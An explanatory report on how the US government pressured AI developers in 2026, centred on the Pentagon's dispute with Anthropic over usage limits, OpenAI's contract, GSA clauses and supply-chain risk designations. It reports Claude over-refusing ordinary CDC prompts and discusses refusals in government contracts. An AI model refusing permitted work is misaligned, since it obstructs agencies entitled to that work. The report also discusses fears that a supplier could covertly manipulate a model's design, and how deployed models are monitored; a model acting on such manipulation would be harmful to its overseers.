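# Government pressure on AI companies' deployment decisions and its effect on safety-focused developers

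## What AI developers promise about safety and what governments can do to them

Government pressure on AI deployment is the use of state power or public money to influence who may use an advanced AI model, for what purposes, and when its developer releases it. Governments apply it through purchasing terms, orders that exclude a supplier, export controls, reviews before release and investigations afterwards. Much of the detailed evidence comes from the United States in 2026, especially from its disputes with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models.

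Officials sometimes press a developer to drop limits on what customers may do with a model, and sometimes to withhold a model because it could help an attacker. Both kinds of pressure reduce the developer's control over its product, but their likely consequences for safety are very different, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

Anthropic's Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic is a safety-focused developer, a company that presents reducing AI risk as a main purpose and accepts some commercial cost for it. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon and other federal agencies. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department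 of War. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which lets its directors weigh safety and social effects alongside profit in ordinary business decisions and decide how to balance them.

A safety-focused developer mostly offers the public safety commitments, which are promises about how it will train, test, release or restrict its models. How far the public can rely on a commitment depends on the mechanisms for enforcing it.

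### Three layers of protection

A large language model such as Claude learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of data and samples its answers from a probability distribution. The same question can therefore get two different replies, and a confident reply can be false. With access to tools, a model can also search online, write and run code, or carry out a long task for its user with little supervision. Developers have to limit such a system in several ways, because its answers do not come from fixed rules that they could find and delete. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's suit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude.

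The first layer of safety is training, in which Anthropic uses various alignment techniques to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. One technique relies on a document that Anthropic calls a constitution. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) recounts in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic trained an earlier model on a short list of principles, using an automated process that rewarded outputs that fit the principles and penalized those that did not. The January 2026 version is 79 pages long and mostly gives reasons, in the hope that a model able to follow reasons will generalize better than one that has only learned rules. Unlike the other layers, training stays with the model even when a customer runs Claude on a closed network. But buyers mostly have to test the model to find out what Anthropic trained into it.

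The second layer is software around the model that monitors how people use it. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a safeguards team looks for violations and may warn a user or slow, suspend or end the user's access. Other safeguards block certain outputs in real time. They also block legitimate work, so Anthropic lets people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted settings. All of these measures require that Anthropic, or someone acting for it, can see the traffic.

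The third layer is the usage policy, the contract terms that state what customers may not do with the model. The public version prohibits designing weapons, writing targeting software and tracking people without their consent, which rules out facial recognition and battlefield management. Anthropic told the court that the policy covers applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". These terms do not prevent misuse by themselves. The supplier has to learn of a breach, usually through the monitoring in the second layer, and then act on it. Without that monitoring, the policy depends largely on the customer keeping its word.

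In a small incident in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the commercial version of the model. The court found that Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record suggested malice or negligence. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly, and it does support a modest version of their complaint, that limits written for the general public can obstruct an agency doing its job.

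### Claude Gov

Anthropic responded to that problem with a separate set of models. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced versions of Claude for agencies that work in classified environments and advertised that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic also said they handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages better than its ordinary models.

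Anthropic told TIME that it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same constitution, and the constitution itself covers only the "mainline, general-access" models. Abiri concludes that Anthropic's elaborate ethical apparatus is a feature of the consumer product and does not constrain the company. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, and a model can learn values from other sources. But the public does not know which principles, if any, replaced the constitution.

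In Claude Gov, the second layer was reduced to one limited monitoring safeguard, which records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block an answer or change the model's behavior.

Anthropic loosened the third layer in steps. *Expanding access to Claude for government* set out the first exceptions, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. Those exceptions did not lift the bans on weapons work, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The court found that by January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Two bans remained throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare,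 in which a weapon kills without human oversight.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists the criteria for granting such exceptions. They include the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal powers, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight over it. An official might understandably object to the last criterion, because it means a private supplier judges how well Congress and the regulators supervise an agency and sets its terms accordingly.

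The two remaining bans were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed a model. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own executives, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. Anthropic cannot alter a deployed Claude model, shut it down, or update it like ordinary software. To change anything, it has to train and deliver a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it for use.

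The government had a more serious worry about the period before delivery, when a supplier that dislikes a customer's plans could in principle train the next model to fail at them. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a majority of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted in September 2026 that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The Pentagon's testing reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because testers can only try the prompts they think of. Yet every AI supplier trains its models before delivery and could do the same. The government therefore needed some further reason to distrust Anthropic in particular, and whether it had one became the central issue in court.

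### The state as customer and the state as sovereign

A government can deal with a developer as a customer or as a sovereign. As a customer, it may decline to buy, end a contract on the agreed terms, or set its own conditions and walk away if the developer refuses them. As a sovereign, it has powers that no customer has. It can penalize a company, forbid others to deal with it, forbid it to sell abroad without a license, or compel it to produce.

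Nobody in the Anthropic dispute denied the first set of powers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Anthropic in February 2026 that other vendors had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. This is an ordinary position for a buyer, and an army has good reason to avoid equipment whose manufacturer wants a say in how the army fights.

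Under a line of cases that began in 1968 with *Pickering v. Board of Education*, American courts give the government more latitude over the speech of its employees and contractors than over that of the general public, because it has operations to run. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that this latitude did not apply to the measures against Anthropic, which it called an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". The measures barred the company from work for every federal agency. They also forbade the government's contractors to deal with Anthropic even on unrelated work, which is known as a secondary boycott. In the court's view, officials announced the measures in a way meant to make an example of Anthropic for other companies.

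A useful test of whether the state has acted as a customer or as a sovereign is what a developer loses by refusing its demands. The state has acted as a customer if the developer loses the sale, and as a sovereign if the developer loses its dealings with third parties or its freedom to refuse. The test is harder to apply when the customer is very large. A clause that the Pentagon puts into every AI contract can shape a whole industry much as a regulation would, without a vote by any legislature, although a company can still keep its limits and forgo the money.

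### Why defense, intelligence and cybersecurity are strategic

These disputes matter more because they concern a strategic sector, meaning one where a state's own security depends on what it can do. Losing a good supplier or falling behind a rival in such a sector can weaken the state's security as well as raise its costs. US law classes some of the systems involved as "national security systems", a category that includes information systems used for intelligence activities, for the command and control of military forces, and for equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.

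Defense and intelligence agencies value AI for its speed, because they collect far more material than their analysts can read or watch. The Pentagon set up Project Maven years before chatbots became popular, to turn large volumes of sensor data into usable intelligence. By early 2026 Claude was part of Palantir's Maven platform. Abiri, drawing on press reports, writes that US Central Command used it during the strikes on Iran for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Central Command kept using it after the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly.

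This dependence gives the government's position much of its force. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a military which builds its work around one supplier's model gives up some control over its own decisions, even if a human officer approves each one. The supplier can build refusals into the model, change it, or withdraw it. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It applies only partly to Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not change a model already in use but could decline to supply the next one. Wei and Shu propose designing military systems so that one model can replace another, which a government can do entirely as a customer.

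Cybersecurity is also strategic because the skill of finding software flaws is useful for both repairing systems and breaking into them. A government may want to use a model and keep it from others, even while distrusting the company that makes it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive security work, and it briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had access. Axios reported that agency heads were scrambling to protect their systems against attacks that used Mythos, while the administration was moving to deploy the same model across the federal government. At the time, the Pentagon was still arguing in court that Anthropic endangered its supply chain.

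### Anthropic's government work before the dispute

Anthropic willingly supplied the US government. It says it began building the partnerships and obtaining the approvals for government work in 2023. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, partly through Palantir, which integrated it into work on classified networks. Also in 2024, Anthropic worked with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, and it says it was the first frontier developer to do so.

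The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for the highest levels of cloud security below classified work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were in force at the time. The Pentagon recorded no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026.

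In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes. Anthropic said the work would include adapting models to the department's data and studying how adversaries might use AI. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar awards, but by early 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. In August 2025 Anthropic also agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

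The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to drop its last two usage bans. By March 2026 the government had moved to exclude the company altogether.

This history raises three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether government pressure makes developers less careful. That depends on what they do with their commitments once keeping them becomes expensive, and on whether pressure toward caution has effects of its own. The second is whether a country benefits from restricting a leading developer's markets. It may protect itself from an unreliable supplier, or it may deprive its own agencies of a tool they need and weaken an industry it wants to lead. The third is who should decide what a model may be used for. Anthropic knows best what Claude can and cannot do reliably, but the government has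 the elected authority, and in this case it also wanted the limits removed.

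## Contracts that demand any lawful use

A usage policy binds a customer only if it forms part of the contract. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that US agencies buying commercial products through the General Services Administration (GSA) usually get the rights in the seller's standard license. The seller's restrictions come with those rights. A large buyer can override those restrictions by writing its own standard clause and specifying that it prevails wherever the two sets of terms conflict.

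An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use the model for anything the law permits and adds no limits beyond those that already bind the government. The supplier's own safety limits remain only where the law imposes the same limits or the supplier has built them into the product.

### The Pentagon's order of January 2026

Hegseth made this Pentagon policy in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a January 9 memorandum to senior leaders. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The order applied to all suppliers and did not name Anthropic, although the Pentagon had already been pressing the company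 on this point for months.

In the same paragraph, Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. He thereby combined separate complaints about slanted answers and limits on use. Slanted answers are a product defect that a buyer can test for, while a ban on some use is a term of sale that can accompany even a perfectly truthful model. GSA officials later combined the two complaints in their draft for civilian agencies.

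Much of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release and told his staff to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Usage policies are a nuisance at that pace because each supplier writes its own, and an officer who works with four models would have to know four sets of rules, none written by the armed forces. A single legal standard, which military lawyers already apply to everything else, is easier to teach and audit. This seems to me the best reason for the clause, and someone can hold it without being hostile to safety.

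"Lawful" is a less stable standard for the Pentagon than for most buyers because some of the limits on military AI come from the department's own policy, which it can change, rather than from statute. Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon wants to offer AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, debated the demand by email and exchanged draft contract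 language. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, whose record included much of this correspondence, Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous warfare mainly for technical reasons. It did not think Claude was reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A model's confident errors become more dangerous when it acts through tools and nobody checks each step. An officer who approves each strike has at least a chance of noticing that the model has picked the wrong building. Better models could eventually make this objection obsolete.

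Anthropic had a technical worry about surveillance too, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But it mainly argued to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The government can already buy a great deal of data about Americans. Most people were protected because nobody had time to read it all, and a capable model removes that protection without any change in the law. Anthropic therefore could not expect to drop the surveillance limit as Claude improved, because a better model would make the problem worse.

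Anthropic defended both limits on technical and moral grounds. In an email of January 15, Amodei presented them as product knowledge, based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and denied that he was second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. The same month, he published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Officials who suspected a moral position behind the engineering advice were right. This made the bargaining harder, since a buyer can't resolve a moral objection with test results, as it can a concern about reliability.

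Michael objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon was also planning work that came close to what Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare prohibited. One project in Hegseth's memorandum would use AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. If an agent prepares every step and an officer approves the result within seconds, reasonable people could disagree about whether a human is still in charge. The Pentagon had good reason to avoid that dispute with a supplier during a war.

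Michael's most concrete complaint, made in a March 24 declaration to the court, was that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. His alarm is understandable, because officers under attack may have only minutes to decide, and the executive who answers the call has neither their intelligence reports nor their responsibility. The court took a milder view, describing the call as part of an offer to permit exceptions. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any place in the chain of command beyond its usage policy.

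I doubt these accounts conflict. A ban without exceptions requires no phone call, but it leaves a commander no permitted way to use the tool in an emergency the drafters didn't foresee. If a contract allows exceptions, someone has to grant them, though the parties could have listed them in advance or let the Pentagon act first and report afterwards. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limit, so Claude would have kept working for an officer who skipped the call, though the officer would have risked a breach of contract.

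Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Nobody established whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use. A supplier may have an innocent reason to ask how a customer is using its product, but the Pentagon already suspected that Anthropic wanted a veto, and the question must have looked like a first step toward using one.

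Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company agree to all lawful uses by February 27 or face penalties. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Negotiators kept drafting even after the government had moved to exclude the company. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest version, "I think we are very close here".

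### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon to deploy its models in classified environments a few hours after the government's announcement against Anthropic. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that observers suspected the limits on use in OpenAI's agreement were weaker or even toothless, because Hegseth had just refused such limits to Anthropic. OpenAI responded by publishing the agreement's main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

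OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had insisted on the first two. But OpenAI's contract first permits the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow refer to existing rules. For example, the contract bars the Pentagon from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause requires human control only where those rules already do. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike.

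The February text required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and with the statutes, executive order and directives that govern intelligence work. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information".

OpenAI said that later changes in the law or government policy would not loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording supports this only in part. The clause on testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, which seems to fix the standard. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives. OpenAI published only the passages it thought relevant, so another provision may address later changes.

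OpenAI relied more on technology. It serves its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers that detect forbidden requests or answers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the Pentagon, and safety researchers with clearances can monitor the system's behavior. OpenAI concluded that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's".

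OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the system, whereas Anthropic could neither monitor Claude Gov in use nor alter it after delivery. It is rather odd that the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might interfere with a deployed model, then accepted an arrangement in which OpenAI openly keeps the means to do so. The published clauses leave open what happens when a classifier blocks something the law allows. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the Pentagon could point to its right to use the system for all lawful purposes.

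OpenAI also argued that a cloud-only service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the device. The argument holds for a drone that has to keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link, but it is less convincing for a system that selects targets in a data center and sends them to weapons over a network. Preventing full autonomy in such a system would depend on the clause on human control.

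The original surveillance terms lasted less than three days. On March 2, after what The Intercept (2026) described as widespread criticism of their vagueness, OpenAI announced additions. The new text forbids the Pentagon to intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon also stated that it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring using purchased personal data, and affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

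Hegseth's order also applies to Google and xAI, because it covers every contract for AI services. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier developers "generally" shared its red lines, and it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all of them. Hegseth remarked that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The two statements can both be true, since a company can hold a principle without asking for it in a contract. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, describes plans to put xAI's model Grok on both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. These plans show that the Pentagon had alternatives to Claude, but they don't show which limits, if any, xAI kept.

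### One request under different terms

These agreements combine contractual bans with technical safeguards. A contractual ban is useful because it can forbid uses that the law allows, but someone has to enforce it. A technical safeguard applies at the moment of the request, whether or not the user is honest. It is also imprecise, because a classifier works from text and usually cannot determine whether the user has a warrant.

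A clause that restates existing law makes an illegal use a breach of contract, so the supplier can end the agreement without waiting for anyone to prosecute. OpenAI says it could terminate on this ground. But the clause places no new limits on the government, which already had to obey the law, so it offers no protection against uses that are harmful but legal.

Suppose a Pentagon analyst buys a year of phone location records on several hundred thousand Americans from a data broker. The analyst asks a model to build a profile of each person, listing their home, workplace, place of worship, doctors and regular companions.

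This is not clearly illegal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. It did not rule on records that anyone can buy. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for commercial data. Other rules restrict what intelligence agencies may keep about Americans and how they may search it, but the analyst may well not need a judge's permission.

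If a contract allows any lawful use and sets no other limits, the Pentagon's lawyers decide whether a requested use is lawful. If they approve it, the supplier has no contractual ground to object and will probably never hear of the request.

Anthropic's limit forbids the project even if the lawyers find it lawful, because profiling hundreds of thousands of people is mass surveillance on any ordinary reading. Profiling a single suspect probably is not, and the cases in between are unclear. But very little would stop the analyst, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts or block an answer. Claude might refuse because of its training, but Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less.

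OpenAI's terms of February 28 give the Pentagon's lawyers more grounds for allowing the profiling of Americans. They could argue that records anyone can buy are not "private information", and that profiling under written procedures for a defined foreign intelligence purpose is not "unconstrained". An analyst with such a purpose would have a fair chance of approval. OpenAI's classifiers might still detect the request, since compiling hundreds of thousands of profiles would be conspicuous.

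The March 2 amendment fits the example almost exactly, because it mentions commercially acquired data. But the new limit begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so a determined lawyer could read it as banning only illegal surveillance. The Pentagon's stated understanding counts against that reading, since it extends the limit to purchased data whether or not the purchase was legal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a wider gap, because an analyst who profiles many Americans while looking for foreign agents could call the result incidental.

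On this request, OpenAI's amended wording is about as strict as Anthropic's, and in one respect stricter, because it covers "domestic surveillance" without the word "mass". OpenAI also has a better chance of noticing a violation. It is therefore too simple to say that Anthropic kept its limits and OpenAI gave its limits up for a contract. It is also harder to explain why the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI so close to those it had refused from Anthropic. The form may have mattered, since OpenAI's limit reads as a shared understanding of existing law and the Pentagon's existing intentions, while Anthropic openly asked for a restriction on lawful conduct. It is also possible that the contract terms were not the main obstacle by then, which the courts later had to consider.

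### The clause for civilian agencies

While the Pentagon was negotiating, GSA was preparing a standard clause for the AI that civilian agencies buy. It circulated a first version in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), alarmed the industry. Under it, suppliers would have granted an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised that limits on lawful purposes in a supplier's own terms of service "would likely be ineffective".

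GSA's draft went further than Hegseth's memorandum because it also covered the model's behavior. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A supplier would therefore have had to give up its usage policy and switch off many of its filters, but could have left the model's trained values unchanged.

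That boundary is hard to apply. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model's refusal came from a filter or from its training, and the principles a developer uses to train its model are arguably a discretionary policy too.

Under the draft's one exception, an agency and a contractor could agree to revise the paragraph that contained the license for a particular order, so a supplier with some bargaining power might have kept a limit on use. Smaller contractors would have had more difficulty. A contractor that sold a service built on somebody else's model would have been responsible for the developer's compliance, even if the developer had no contract with the government.

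If the analyst with the location records had worked in a civilian agency, the March draft would have removed nearly every obstacle except the law. The clause would have overridden the supplier's ban on tracking people, and a filter that enforced the ban would have put the contractor in breach. The contractor would have had to offer any tools it had for keeping personal data out of the system, but the agency would have chosen the settings.

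GSA's revised draft of June 17 dropped both the any-lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), only the commercially available features needed to fulfill the contract. Under that license, whether the civilian analyst's request was allowed would have depended on what the agency had ordered. A supplier that objects to profiling could have seen the work described in the order and declined it, as suppliers normally can.

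The June draft made one requirement stricter. The March draft had asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles", under which a model must be truthful and must not favor ideological dogmas. The June draft told them to ensure compliance. Pullin and colleagues warned contractors to check how their suppliers' safety policies handle politically and socially sensitive questions. GSA had dropped the explicit ban on refusals, but an official who disliked a model's refusals could perhaps still have objected to them as bias.

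GSA issued the final text at the end of September, K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It was a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from GSA's own regulations that works as policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into a formal rule. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19. GSA planned to add it on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies buy many commercial products. A formal rulemaking with public comment is still to follow.

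Will's account of the changes since June mentions no return of the any-lawful-purpose license or the ban on refusals. Wiley Rein noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. But this matters much less when the clause grants no general right to every lawful use, because a supplier's ban on a particular use is then less likely to conflict with it.

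GSA also cut most of the language on unbiased AI. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", as Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, also thought the text was much improved, but he saw "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which nobody has defined, and may suspend a model at any time.

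The final clause also puts some pressure on contractors to be cautious. They must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The March draft included a similar duty along with its ban on refusals. GSA evidently wanted to know when a supplier made its model less safe, even while trying to overrule the supplier's decisions about what the model should refuse.

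## Powers to exclude a supplier or compel it

At their meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's standard clause by the deadline, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day.

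The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out the next day, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, that the two threats are hard to reconcile. Hegseth did not express any worry at the meeting about depending on a supplier the Pentagon could not control, which might have explained both threats. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to compromise. If he did distrust the company's engineers, an order compelling Anthropic to keep supplying models would have left the same engineers building them.

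### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which allows the government to exclude the supplier. Two statutes authorize these designations. Under Section 3252 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, the danger must come from an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader in nearly every respect but gives the supplier more protection.

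| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What it protects | National security systems and the information technology bought for them | Nearly all information technology, including cloud services |
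| Advice required first | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | Joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers |
| Notice to the supplier | None | 30 days to respond, which an urgent security interest can postpone |
| Court review | None if the Pentagon withholds its reasons, though lawyers dispute how far this bar extends | Federal appeals court in Washington |

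Under either statute, the official in charge must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Congress must then receive an explanation that includes the milder measures the agency considered and why they were inadequate.

*The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Congress passed Section 3252 in 2011 in response to a foreign intelligence service entering the Pentagon's classified networks through malware on a USB drive. Congress apparently had foreign spies in mind, which would explain why the target gets no warning. Until December 2024, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. Congress removed that requirement from the statute, but the Pentagon's own regulations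 still require the intelligence assessment.

Both statutes let an agency exclude the supplier from a competition or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor, but neither lets the agency forbid other companies to trade with it. Under Section 3252, the instruction to a contractor must concern a national security system, and the Pentagon's regulations do not cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally to its government work. The Supply Chain Security Act also covers ordinary office technology, and it lets an agency determine that a supplier is not a responsible source.

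Section 3252 covers threats from "an adversary", while the 2018 Supply Chain Security Act covers threats from "any person", a difference that matters a great deal for an American company. Section 3252 does not define an adversary, and the government argued that the word covers any "opponent in a contest, conflict, or dispute". Rozenshtein objects that this would expose every vendor that haggles over terms. The government doesn't need the argument under the 2018 Act. That Act also ends its list of threats with "otherwise manipulate" where Section 3252 has "otherwise subvert", and a developer with no hostile purpose can more easily manipulate a model's design than subvert it. Two courts later reached opposite results on the two designations. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's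 petitions in September 2026, a month after the court in California had ruled for the company on Section 3252.

A government-wide ban needs more than one agency's decision. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, explain that the 2018 act allows one through an interagency council, with separate exclusion orders from the defense secretary, the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence. They found only one publicly reported use of either statute before 2026. In September 2025, the director of national intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. No American company was known to have been designated under either law.

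### From February 27 to March 5

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's 5:00 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period.

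Hegseth followed with a post on X at 5:14 p.m., according to the copy in Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026). He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

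Taken literally, this secondary boycott could have closed Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both large Pentagon contractors, provide the cloud computing Anthropic runs on, and each owns at least a tenth of its stock. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that Congress had to pass a law to impose a similar restriction on the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order, and suggested that he could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the same lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". A contractor reading the post in the first week of March could not have known that the Pentagon would later disown it.

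The formal steps came after the announcement. Michael's risk memorandum is dated March 2. On March 3 Hegseth signed the determination under Section 3252 and wrote to the congressional committees. Anthropic received two letters on March 4, one under each statute. The notice under the 2018 Supply Chain Security Act applied to all of the company's products and services covered by the act, took effect immediately and had no end date. Under that act, a supplier gets 30 days to answer before an agency acts, unless the agency relies on the exception for urgent security interests. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination behind this notice, also dated March 3, until March 19.

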